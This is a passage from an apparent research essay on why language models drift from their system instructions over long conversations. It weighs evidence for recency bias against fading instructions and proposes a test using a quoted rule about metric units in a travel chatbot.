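Existing evidence suggests that a preference for recent messages can't fully explain drift. In *StateWise*, Llama 3.1 8B followed a withdrawn rule in 11 per cent of the replies after the change, so an old instruction sometimes overrode a newer one. In the experiment by Leins and colleagues, the friend asked neutral questions and never told the student to behave differently, yet the persona faded.

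The evidence on the direction of drift is mixed. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) asked three models to keep up a sarcastic or cold manner for 100 turns. The sarcastic replies became less hostile and the cold ones warmer as each model moved back towards its usual style, as expected if the instruction loses influence and habit takes over. But Li and colleagues found that chatbots also drifted towards their partner's instructions, which fits a preference for recent text.

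The improvement in *DIAL* shows that training can change how much a model drifts. It doesn't settle which account is right, because training on long contexts could teach a model either to retrieve old instructions better or to give them more weight. The same paper also suggests that such training isn't always enough. A version with the same long-context training that relied on a written label, given only in the first turn, lost the concept from the second turn onwards.

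The most direct test would be to quote a rule without endorsing it. Late in the conversation, the customer could ask the travel chatbot to correct the spelling in a paragraph containing the sentence "Use metric units", and then ask how far it is to the next village. If the model had been using miles and now switches to kilometres, the quotation probably triggered the original rule. To check that the model isn't just copying a recent phrase, researchers would repeat the test with a system prompt that never mentioned metric units.
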